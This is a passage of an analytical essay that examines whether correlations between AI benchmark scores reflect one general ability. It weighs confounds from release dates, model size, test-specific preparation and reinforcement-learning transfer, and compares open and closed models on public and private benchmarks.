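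## How much of the correlation comes from release dates

Newer AI models beat older ones at almost everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate if the sample of models covers enough years. Epoch AI warns about this for its own correlations. These made-up scores show how misleading the effect can be:

| Model | Year | Coding test | Mathematics test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 25 | 25 |
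| C | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| E | 2025 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Across all six models, scores on the two tests correlate at 0.95. Within each year they correlate at −1, so the better a model is at coding, the worse it is at mathematics. The 0.95 reflects only the improvement in both scores between 2023 and 2025, and is not evidence that a single ability produces both.

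Among recent models, newer ones still tend to score higher on many tests, but not all. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports rank correlations between a model's release date and its success rate on six benchmarks. The correlation is 0.94 for hacking challenges, 0.87 for both Terminal-Bench (work on a computer's command line) and FrontierMath, and 0.73 for Humanity's Last Exam. It is only 0.41 for SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, and 0.07 for HealthBench, which tests medical conversations. If models rank almost in order of release date on two tests, their scores on those tests will be correlated even if the tests measure different skills.

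### Removing the trend

In April 2026, Krakauer measured the effect of release dates. He collected scores for 39 models from February 2019 to December 2025 on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all of MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and GPQA Diamond (hard science questions).

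For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores by release date. The line rises by 9 points a year for MMLU and by 34 for MATH. He then subtracted the line, which leaves how far each model is above or below the typical score for its date, and repeated the principal component analysis on what was left:

| | Original scores | Trend removed |
|---|---|---|
| First component, 5 benchmarks and 19 models | 90% | 77% |
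| First component, 4 benchmarks and 22 models | 93% | 81% |
| Average correlation, 5 benchmarks | about 0.87 | 0.71 |

All ten correlations between the five benchmarks stayed positive, ranging from 0.47 to 0.90. A model that scores high for its release date on one of these benchmarks therefore usually does so on the others, unlike the models in the made-up table.

(Krakauer gives the original average as 0.82, but he also gives that figure for a different set of eight benchmarks. If five tests have nearly equal weights and the first component holds 90% of the variance, their average correlation must be about 0.87. His counts of pairs disagree as well. He reports 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, which have only 15 pairs, and 15 among five benchmarks, which have only 10. The number 28 belongs to the set of eight.)

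The fall from 90% to 77% makes release dates look less important than they are. The correlation r between two tests splits exactly into a part that follows the date and a part that doesn't:

r = R₁R₂ + √[(1 − R₁²)(1 − R₂²)] · r′

Here R₁² and R₂² are the shares of variance that release date accounts for on each test, and r′ is the correlation after removing the trend. Krakauer found shares from 47% for GSM8K to 72% for GPQA Diamond. If the share were 60% on every test, the correlation would be 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.71, or 0.88, which is close to the real average. Release date therefore accounts for about two thirds of the correlation in his sample. The 77% looks high because it is a share of only the variance left after the trend is removed.

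That doesn't make two thirds of the correlation spurious, because if developers had steadily raised a single general ability, most of the increase would be in the trend. Zhu (2026) notes in *One Capability or Many?* that a similar adjustment removes some real progress.

Zhu's data are newer than Krakauer's, and more consistent because a single organisation, Artificial Analysis, ran all the tests. They cover 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Removing the trend lowered the first factor's share of the variance jointly explained by three factors from 74.5% to 59.6%. The size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33, and the drop was 24 points when Zhu kept only one configuration of each model. But parallel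 analysis supported exactly one factor both before and after the adjustment.

### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also claims that the general factor became stronger and then weaker. He divided the models into four periods and analysed each one separately, using the four benchmarks other than GPQA Diamond:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
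| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

In his account, companies in 2023 all followed the same recipe of larger models and more data, so their models differed mainly in how far they had scaled up. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 then improved most at problems that need long chains of steps, and a second dimension began to appear in benchmark scores.

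Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. They are also too few to show that the first factor weakened. The average correlation in the last period was 0.43, and with four models the 95% interval around a single correlation of that size runs from about −0.91 to 0.98. If four models took four unrelated tests, the first component would explain about 60% of the variance on average.

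Krakauer puts more weight on a comparison between the two middle periods, with seven models in each and GPQA Diamond included, where the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%. He argues that release dates can't explain this, since a period lasts only a few months. But the earlier period lasted thirteen months, and MATH scores rose by about 37 points in that time on his own trend line, so some of the 92% probably comes from release dates.

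Another possible cause is that the later models were closer together in ability, which weakens correlations, as with Spearman's students at Columbia. Suppose again that each score is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to the test. A first component of 92% on five tests corresponds to a correlation of 0.90, which means the shared part has nine times the variance of the specific part. If the next group of models has half the spread in the shared part, that variance falls to a quarter of what it was, or 2.25 times that of the specific part. The correlation drops to 0.69 and the first component to 75%, although the tests measure the same things as before. This would be enough to produce Krakauer's result, and it is plausible because the average score rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, which left the models less room to differ.

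Real scores show the same effect. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera et al., 2024) compared benchmarks using groups of randomly chosen models and groups of models ranked next to each other. The benchmarks agreed less about the closely ranked models, especially in small groups, and almost never agreed about the top three. The correlation among the leading models of one year should therefore be low, even if a single ability accounts for most of the differences between models over a longer period.

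A later version of the Open LLM Leaderboard provides better evidence that strong models have become more varied. Sha and Zhao (*BenchScope*, 2026) sorted 4,576 models by total score on six tests and analysed them 500 at a time. For each group, they calculated an effective number of dimensions, which is 1 if one component holds all the variance and 6 if six components share it equally. It was 2.65 for the weakest models, 1.40 for those in the upper middle and 2.52 for the strongest. They think the strongest models vary more because developers trained them in different ways, such as to reason or to follow instructions. The models in each group had similar totals, so a narrow range of ability is a less obvious explanation here than in Krakauer's comparison. But these are open-weight models, many of them variants of one another, and the leading commercial models may not follow this pattern.

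### Negative correlations that arithmetic guarantees

Krakauer's other argument for specialisation uses the correlations that remain after he removes the first component from the five benchmarks. Seven of the ten are negative, and the average of all ten is −0.24. He concludes that, apart from the general factor, models trade off one skill against another.

The average can't support this conclusion, because the method produces a figure near −0.25 regardless of the models. The five benchmarks have weights between 0.44 and 0.46 on the first component, close to the equal weighting of 1/√5, or 0.447. Removing the component is therefore almost the same as subtracting each model's average from its standardised scores.

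Call the remainders for K tests e₁ to e_K. For every model they add up to zero, so their sum has no variance. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances, which gives

0 = Var(e₁ + … + e_K) = Kv + K(K − 1)c

where v is the average variance of a remainder and c is the average covariance between two of them. Solving for c gives −v/(K − 1). If the remainders have similar variances, their average correlation is close to

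c/v = −1/(K − 1)

For five tests, this correlation is −0.25. A model can't score above its own average on every test, so a relative strength on one means a relative weakness on at least one other. With two tests, the correlation would be exactly −1.

The same arithmetic applies to each test separately. GPQA Diamond's correlations with the other four tests are 0.59, −0.15, −0.68 and −0.80, which average −0.26. Because the correlation with MATH is so high, the other three had to average about −0.53. The lowest, with GSM8K, is therefore weak evidence of a sharp trade-off between science and school mathematics. When Krakauer removed only the time trend, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at +0.47, so models that were ahead on one were usually ahead on the other, though less reliably than on other pairs of tests.

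Particular pairs can still be informative if their remaining correlation is far from the average. Questionnaire designers use a similar rule to find overlapping questions. For example, *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions* flags two questions if their remaining correlation is more than 0.2 above the average. Among the benchmarks, MATH and GPQA Diamond (0.59) and GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53) are both about 0.8 above the average. This suggests that one group of benchmarks tests difficult reasoning and another tests simpler step-by-step work.

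With 19 models, even these groups are uncertain. The correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond was 0.92 in the period up to March 2024 and only 0.13 in the next period. The groups may also reflect difficulty instead of separate skills. As models improve, their scores on easy tests rise first and then level off near 100%, while scores on hard tests rise later. A method that assumes straight-line relationships can then find two groups of tests even if all the scores depend on a single ability.

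A different calculation avoids the forced negative average. *Benchmarking Multilingual Document Understanding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares 45 models on 13 tasks and, for each pair of tasks, controls for a model's average score on the other eleven. The average correlation fell from 0.66 to 0.09, close to the 0.08 or so that would remain if all the tasks shared one factor and nothing else. Some correlation would remain in that case because an average of eleven tasks is a slightly noisy measure of the factor. Tasks of the same type still correlated at 0.38, compared with 0.07 for tasks of different types, so there were some narrower abilities too, but no sign of a general trade-off.

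### Size, compute and developer

Two models with the same release date can differ in many other ways. In March 2024 Anthropic introduced Claude 3 Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, in descending order of price and capability. Krakauer's trend line gives all three almost the same expected score on each test, so after the adjustment Opus is still above Haiku on every test. Some of the remaining correlation of 0.71 probably comes from such gaps between large and small models. Krakauer had parameter counts for only 13 of his 39 models, too few to check this.

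Open-weight models have published sizes, so researchers can control for size. When Kearns did this, the average correlation between 19 tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the first component's share of the variance fell from 62% to 49%. Sha and Zhao controlled for size in 3,502 models and found that all 15 pairs of tests still correlated positively, though the correlation between MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, fell from about 0.50 to 0.32.

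In a selection of 188 mostly well-known models, however, MATH and MuSR correlated at −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute much of this reversal to the different mix of sizes in the selection. That is unlikely, because in their own figures, controlling for size leaves the correlation at −0.63 in the selection and 0.32 in the larger group. How the models were selected may matter more. If models become well known for being very good at something, the well-known ones that are weak on one test will tend to be strong on another, even if models in general show no such trade-off.

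Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is harder to separate from release date because newer models usually get more of it. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best scores that models reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, estimates from earlier models still held for later ones. In mathematical reasoning, the best scores at a given level of compute kept rising. Progress on most of these tests therefore followed increases in compute, while mathematics scores also rose for other reasons, which could include training aimed at mathematics.

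Zhu tried to control for compute and date together, using the 58 configurations with known compute. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that this is because date and compute overlap, but overlap can't be the full explanation, since a regression on both removes at least as much variance from every test as a regression on date alone. The first factor's share can still be higher after adjusting for both if the adjustment shrinks the other factors even more. So the smaller drop doesn't show that compute is unimportant.

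A more complete approach would estimate the effects of date, compute and developer on each benchmark, then correlate the remaining variation in scores across benchmarks. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates these effects for one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and finds that increased scale is the main source of progress at the frontier. Extending this to many benchmarks would be difficult for the models people care about most, because companies often don't publish the size of their largest models or how much text they trained them on.

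Even complete data would not settle why the scores rise together. One company's models might beat others with the same release date and compute on every test, and that lead could come from general ability or from more practice in every subject. Subtracting the developer's average would remove the lead in either case. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to change how much practice a model gets for a test while keeping the rest of its training the same.

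## Giving every model the same preparation for a test

Researchers can't undo a model's past practice, but they can give every model more. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares this to altitude training. Runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. The organisers didn't ban such training, and other athletes took it up.

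"Training on the test task" means training a model on the kind of task a benchmark uses. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer text to pre-training, or choose data sources by how much they improve benchmark scores. This is legitimate and hard to avoid, whereas putting the benchmark's own questions into the training data is cheating.

The study covered 56 base models and asked whether newer ones did better than older ones that had used the same amount of compute. It fitted this equation to their accuracy A:

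A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

C is pre-training compute, r is the score from guessing, and c is the point at which models start to beat guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both tests. The researchers also recreated the lead by giving practice only to copies of the older models. The copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K, and further training for both groups removed the gap.

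Much of newer models' advantage on MMLU came from its multiple-choice format, and they didn't seem to know more than older models. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally score a model by which answer it finds the most probable continuation of the question, and newer models had almost no lead on either. When the models were instead shown all four answers and asked to pick one, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the multiple-choice format from MMLU cut their lead there to less than a point.

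This is a very simple form of eval-shaped skill. It also shows how practice can make scores correlate, since skill with one format raised scores on three tests at once.

### Training before testing

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. The models came from six open-weight families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Pythia, GPT-2 and Yi) and had between 70 million and 14 billion parameters. The benchmarks covered language understanding, common sense, general question answering, science, mathematics and medicine, mostly with multiple-choice questions.

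For each benchmark, the researchers fine-tuned every model on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's own training set. They trained for five passes through the examples at each of three learning rates, kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, and scored it on the test questions. This produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of the 61 original models and 24 benchmarks. Each score therefore measures what a model can achieve after preparation for that test, which the researchers call its potential.

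To compare two benchmarks' rankings, Zhang and colleagues used Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put 88% of pairs of models in the same order on average, up from 76%. Tau is usually lower than the rank correlation that Epoch AI uses. For scores that follow a bell curve, a τ of 0.52 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.71, close to Epoch's 0.73, and 0.76 corresponds to about 0.92.

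| | Before equal preparation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average τ, all pairs of benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| τ between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| First component's share of variance | 70% | 86% |
| Second component's share | 13% | 7% |
| First component's share, Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. It rose most for some pairs that had seemed unrelated. In NQ-Open, models answer factual questions without answer options, while in WiC they judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The τ between these two tests was −0.11 before the extra training and 0.68 after it. Someone who saw only the original scores could easily have concluded that the tests measured separate abilities.

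Lighter preparation had a smaller effect. When the researchers put five worked examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning the models, the average τ was 0.61.

The choice of benchmarks probably strengthened the result somewhat. Zhang and colleagues left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models didn't improve with training, so the findings apply to benchmarks on which training improves most models' scores. They also dropped one whose original ranking correlated negatively with 23 of the 24 others, which they attributed to an odd prompt.

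### What equal practice does to the explanations

Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggested that the second factor in their rank-2 score table might reflect task preparation. Equal preparation roughly halved the second component in the new experiment, which supports this idea, though the experiment used different models. Zhang and colleagues call the new table "essentially rank one". That is a fair description of the Qwen models, but across all 61 models 14% of the variance lies outside the first component. The two tables also measure different things, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos used models as their developers released them, while every score in the new table comes from a different specialist.

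The result is also evidence against a purely contingent explanation, in which developers raise many separate abilities together. If differences in overall effort had been the main cause of the correlations, as with the imaginary companies, equal practice should have weakened them, but it strengthened almost all of them. Unequal practice had mostly made the models' rankings differ more between benchmarks, so something else must have made the rankings similar.

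Part of the increase in agreement could be due to chance, because some small models were only guessing on some tests before fine-tuning, which made their order random. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by treating two models as tied when their scores did not differ significantly. Agreement still rose from 0.58 before fine-tuning to 0.77 after it, so chance accounts for only a small part of the change. It is harder to know whether the preparation was equal, because a few thousand examples may not make up for differences in the models' pre-training.

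### Predicting the rankings from perplexity

Fine-tuning might have created the agreement instead of revealing it, for example by teaching all the models the same tricks. To test this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well each model predicts ordinary text. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

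The researchers used Wikipedia articles, Stack Exchange questions and scientific abstracts from 2025, after the release of all the models. They left out the Gemma models, which their software measured unreliably. For base models, the ranking by perplexity before fine-tuning agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning, with an average τ of 0.78. So the common dimension was already there before fine-tuning.

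For instruction-tuned models the figure was only 0.51, which fits Burnell and colleagues' finding that tuned models tend to be worse at predicting text. After all the models had trained for both the benchmarks and the ordinary text, agreement between perplexity and benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 to 0.74. The separate language-modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found may therefore be largely due to differences in tuning.

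### Whether the common dimension is just scale

The first component rises with pre-training compute, and the largest model in the sample has about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, much of the agreement disappeared:

| Group of models | τ before | τ after |
|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 2 to 3 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.70 |
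| 7 to 8 billion parameters | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 billion parameters | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| Yi family | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Pythia family | 0.25 | 0.88 |

A τ of 0.28 means that two benchmarks rank 64% of model pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The Yi models, which all had similar amounts of compute, show almost the same result. These low figures mean that most of the agreement in the full sample comes from comparing large models with small ones. They don't prove that ability depends only on scale, because the groups are small and correlations are weaker among similar test-takers.

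The Pythia family is the most informative. Its eight models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on 300 billion tokens from the same collection of text. Before fine-tuning, their rankings on different benchmarks had little in common, but afterward the larger models did better on nearly all of them, so the common dimension in their scores is almost certainly size.

The larger Pythia models got no extra work on medicine or common sense, yet with the same practice they became better at both than the smaller models. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that every ability needs separate work. But it doesn't settle whether larger models have more general ability or just room for more separate skills, a question Kearns's results also left open.

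### From small open models to the frontier

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar pattern in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models and on five harder benchmarks, including GPQA. The models they tested had up to 70 billion parameters. But they compared older models with newer ones, and nobody has published a train-before-test ranking of the leading commercial models. Some companies don't make it easy for outsiders to fine-tune their models, and many newer benchmarks have no training set.

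The result may well be different for frontier models. The 24 benchmarks included no agentic tasks, and the 61 models were released before reasoning models became common. Leading models are also probably closer to one another in size than the models in the sample, which range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so they may behave more like the group with 7 to 8 billion. If so, their rankings would still differ a lot between benchmarks after equal preparation.

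The same method could test whether Claudiness, the Claude models' relative strength at agentic tasks, comes only from practice. If it does, giving Claude and GPT models the same additional agentic training should shrink it, just as the second component shrank here. If Claude stayed ahead, practice would be a less likely explanation.

### Reinforcement learning and brittle gains

The experiments so far trained models on examples with known answers, but Sutskever's criticism was about reinforcement learning. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what models learn from this kind of training, using Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

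They trained one copy of each model on a benchmark's training questions and another, the "oracle", on the test questions themselves. They then calculated

gap = (oracle's score − normal copy's score) / oracle's score

The gap was close to zero. On HeadQA, a set of Spanish medical exam questions, the 7B model went from 52.2% to 75.2% with normal training, and the oracle reached 75.6%. Training on a tenth of the training questions produced nine tenths of the normal copy's gain, which suggests that the model was learning how to handle such questions more than learning medicine.

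Chen and colleagues conclude that testing a model on unseen questions no longer shows whether it generalises. A more favourable interpretation is that the model generalised well to new questions of the same kind. Either way, its score on new questions of a familiar kind doesn't show how well it would do on other kinds.

To find out, they trained each model on 2,000 mathematics problems that were close together in meaning, as measured by a text-embedding model. They then tested it on five groups of problems at increasing distances from the training set. The figures show the change in accuracy compared with the untrained model, in percentage points:

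| Distance from the training problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The fading gains are what we would expect if the skill were specific to the eval's format. The evidence for actual harm is weak, because each group has only 80 problems and a loss of 2.5 points is two problems. The steady decline in both models is more convincing, though both took the same tests.

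Another stress test used mathematics problems that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten to include a false premise, which the tested model had to follow. One problem defined speed as time divided by distance and asked for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The correct answer is 1/60, but the model answered 60. The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on normal problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%.

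Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge and can't reason flexibly. That claim is too strong, since the model got 41% of the altered problems right. They also don't report how the models did on these problems before reinforcement learning. The models may have learned to ignore strange rules during pre-training, in which case the result is weak evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning.

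The difficulty of the practice problems mattered too. On a balanced mathematics test, the 3B model scored 69% without extra training, 72% after practising the easiest problems and 78.5% after practising the hardest. Choosing the best version of each model by its score on this same test inflates all the trained scores somewhat, but how well practice transfers still seems to depend partly on what a model practises.

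### Practice in one simulated workplace

Training a much larger model gave a more encouraging result. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model with 357 billion parameters, to do customer support for a simulated seller of computer parts. The company has more than 2,500 records, such as orders, products and warranty policies, and the model can use 23 tools to search or change them. For example, the model might have to find out why the parts in a customer's order don't fit together, recommend a replacement and work out the new price.

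Experts wrote a list of criteria for each task. GLM 4.6 went through 1,000 training tasks once, making 16 attempts at each. Another language model judged the final answers, and the reward was the share of criteria that an answer met. The training rule, GRPO, favours attempts that do better than the others at the same task.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corecraft, 150 held-out tasks | Customer support in the same company | 25.4% | 36.8% |
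| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| BFCL Parallel | Calling several software functions at once | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | Calling one function | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The gains on τ²-Bench Retail and Toolathlon are about 70% as large as the gain on Corecraft itself, measured on the logit scale to allow for different starting points. The Toolathlon gain is more impressive because that benchmark's tasks include managing servers and grading students' assignments. Out of 108 Toolathlon tasks, the number the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19.

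A purely narrow skill would not have transferred to the external tests, but several small abilities that the tests share could explain the transfer without any rise in general ability. All the external tests involve calling tools, and most also involve looking things up and following rules. Mehta and colleagues found that the trained model was better at comparing dates and doing steps in the right order, which would help in almost any office task.

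The Corecraft scores also show how much preparation can distort a comparison. After training, GLM 4.6 beat Claude Opus 4.5 (33.5%) and almost matched GPT-5.1 (36.9%) on the held-out tasks. The trained model hadn't practised Toolathlon, and there it ranked between Grok-4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which had scored only 7.2% on Corecraft.

All six authors work at Surge AI, which sells reinforcement learning environments, so the company benefits if customers believe that its environments teach general skills. The paper credits the transfer to Corecraft's quality, diversity and realism, but its experiment can't show this because it used one model and didn't compare Corecraft with a simpler or less realistic environment. The authors list such comparisons as future work. They say that Toolathlon gains were broadest in categories with a structure like Corecraft's, but they give category scores only for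 the trained model, so readers can't check this claim.

The two reinforcement learning studies conflict less than they first appear to. Chen and colleagues also saw gains on problems fairly close to the practice material. Mehta and colleagues reported no scores on anything as far from customer support as mathematics or video, so it is unclear whether the training improved more than office work with tools.

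## Public and private benchmarks compared

Researchers can give models equal practice only if they can retrain them. For other models, they can compare scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones, whose unpublished questions are hard to train on. Models tuned more heavily to public benchmarks should do relatively worse on private ones.

*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) compares results on public and private benchmarks for open-weight models and closed models, which people can use online but can't download. It covers nine public and eight private benchmarks, with about 110 data points.

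Each data point is a lag in months. Ihle set a series of thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open model to do so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds when it came out on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek's open model R1 crossed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each.

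In May 2026, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on the private ones. In both sets, the lag had been smallest around the release of R1 and had grown since.

Ihle runs WeirdML, one of the private benchmarks. In its 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, a model must work out what is odd about some data and write code that handles it. A model makes five attempts in each run and keeps the best result. Its score is the average over several runs of every task. Open models caught up more slowly on WeirdML than R1's 4.3 months would suggest. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post about WeirdML, they had not matched OpenAI's o1 models 11 months after o1-preview came out.

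### Epoch AI's smaller estimate

Epoch AI also used ECI in May 2026 to estimate that the best open models had been four months, or 8 points, behind on average since January, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. An 8-point gap is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated a lag of three months and 7 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap was down to five points on 1 September 2026.

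For each day in the period, Epoch AI took the best open model and looked for the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule favors open models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in just 5% of resampled versions of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model to have the higher ECI, the lag rose to six months. The two estimates match the range Ihle found on public benchmarks, although ECI also includes some private ones.

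However, the two methods don't measure quite the same thing. A reader asked Ihle how the open model Kimi K2.5 could be ten months behind on one data point when closed models only about six months older had beaten it. This can happen because a new open model can close several old gaps at once. Suppose the best open score jumps from 30% to 50%, and different closed models had crossed 35%, 40%, 45% and 50% twelve, ten, eight and six months earlier. The new model is six months behind, but the four data points average nine months.

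This makes it risky to compare Ihle's 8 to 10 months directly with Epoch AI's four. The comparison between public and private benchmarks is safer, since Ihle used the same rule for both. It could still be inaccurate if private benchmarks cover fewer open models, because the jumps between tested models would then be larger. Ihle tried to prevent this by discarding any threshold where a missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly.

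### Tuning that the general factor absorbs

The difference between the two lags matters for the general factor because tuning can affect many public scores at once. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) describes how this might happen. Leading American companies pay enormous sums for new reinforcement learning environments, and companies slightly behind, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. Lambert thinks Chinese companies can currently keep up on any test in a popular index if somebody can build an environment that mirrors it.

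Let Gᵢ be whatever raises model i's scores on all tests, whether general ability or overall effort. Let Tᵢ be the extra lift from tuning for public tests, and Sᵢⱼ the part specific to test j. Then

public score = Gᵢ + Tᵢ + Sᵢⱼ

private score = Gᵢ + Sᵢⱼ

If G, T and S are independent of one another, two public tests have G and T in common, while any other pair has only G:

Cov(public, public) = Var(G) + Var(T)

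Cov(private, private) = Cov(public, private) = Var(G)

Suppose G has a variance of 1.7 and the other two terms each have a variance of 1:

| Pair of tests | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Both public | 2.7 | 0.73 |
| Both private | 1.7 | 0.63 |
| One public, one private | 1.7 | 0.54 |

Someone with only the public scores would find a correlation of 0.73, the same as Epoch AI's median, and could not tell, even from the residuals, that 37% of the shared variance came from tuning. A single factor fits G + T as one quantity and leaves only S in the residuals, so a heavily tuned model looks more capable.

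Private tests reveal tuning to public tests, but an index that mixes both kinds still counts part of the gain from tuning as general capability. Suppose a model's general level is G and tuning raises its public scores by T. If a share p of the tests is public and all tests count equally, the index estimates the model's level at about G + pT. Its residuals then average (1 − p)T on public tests and −pT on private ones. With three quarters of the tests public, the model would score slightly better than predicted on most tests (by 0.25T) and much worse on the rest (by 0.75T). These low scores could easily be mistaken for a weakness in the subjects that the private tests happen to cover.

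Tuning doesn't always strengthen the correlations, though. In general, the covariance between two public tests is

Var(G + T) = Var(G) + Var(T) + 2Cov(G, T)

Ihle's results suggest that open models have a lower G and a higher T, which makes the last term negative. When two equally large groups of models are a distance D apart, the gap adds D²/4 to the covariance between tests. If progress is steady, D is proportional to the lag between open and closed models. A lag of five months on public benchmarks instead of nine therefore reduces the gap's contribution to (5/9)², or 31%, of what it would otherwise be. Tuning weakens the correlations here because it hides a real difference between models, but it strengthens them when developers whose models are otherwise about equally good tune to different degrees.

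So Ihle's results are evidence that the general factor can include undetected effects of tuning, but not that tuning explains much of the factor's strength. A direct check would be whether correlations between public and private tests are lower than those within each set, as in the table. Ihle measured lags and did not report these correlations.

Ho and colleagues found earlier that models looked less than three months more capable on benchmarks that large developers report. Their figure was an average over all models, so it could have hidden a larger effect among open models.

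### What the shared trend adds

The public and private sets share no benchmarks, yet the lag followed a similar course in both. There would be little reason to expect this if public scores measured only tuning. Ihle concludes that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost half but still contain useful information about capability. Ihle also concludes that the agreement between the two sets suggests, but does not demonstrate, that the trend is real.

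That seems about right, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both curves include many of the same models, and one unusually good release, R1, could have produced the low point in each. Lags also have not grown everywhere. In tests of hacking skills by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), two recent open models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

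Ihle suspects that task preparation also raises private scores, though by less than public ones. If it adds bT to each private score, with b between 0 and 1, the covariance between a public and a private test is Var(G) + b·Var(T), so even the correlation between them would partly reflect tuning.

### Other reasons for the longer private lag

The public and private benchmarks cover different subjects. The public set includes school mathematics, exam questions and coding exercises, while the private set includes abstract puzzles, research mathematics and long software tasks. Open models were furthest behind in Ihle's "reasoning" category, but all three benchmarks in it are private, so the data can't separate the effect of the subject from that of secrecy. Open models may be worse at unfamiliar problems, which would be a real difference in ability and would explain the gap without any tuning.

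Later results from Epoch AI also show that the lag depends on the subject. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on a separate cybersecurity index. *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Both lags are longer than the four months on the general index.

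Four of the eight private benchmarks are also only partly private. Two are FrontierMath and its Tier 4, which the study counts separately. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The other two are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, whose questions go to models through commercial services, so closed developers receive them on their own systems. If any developers benefited from this access, they were probably the closed ones, which would make the lag on private benchmarks look longer than it is.

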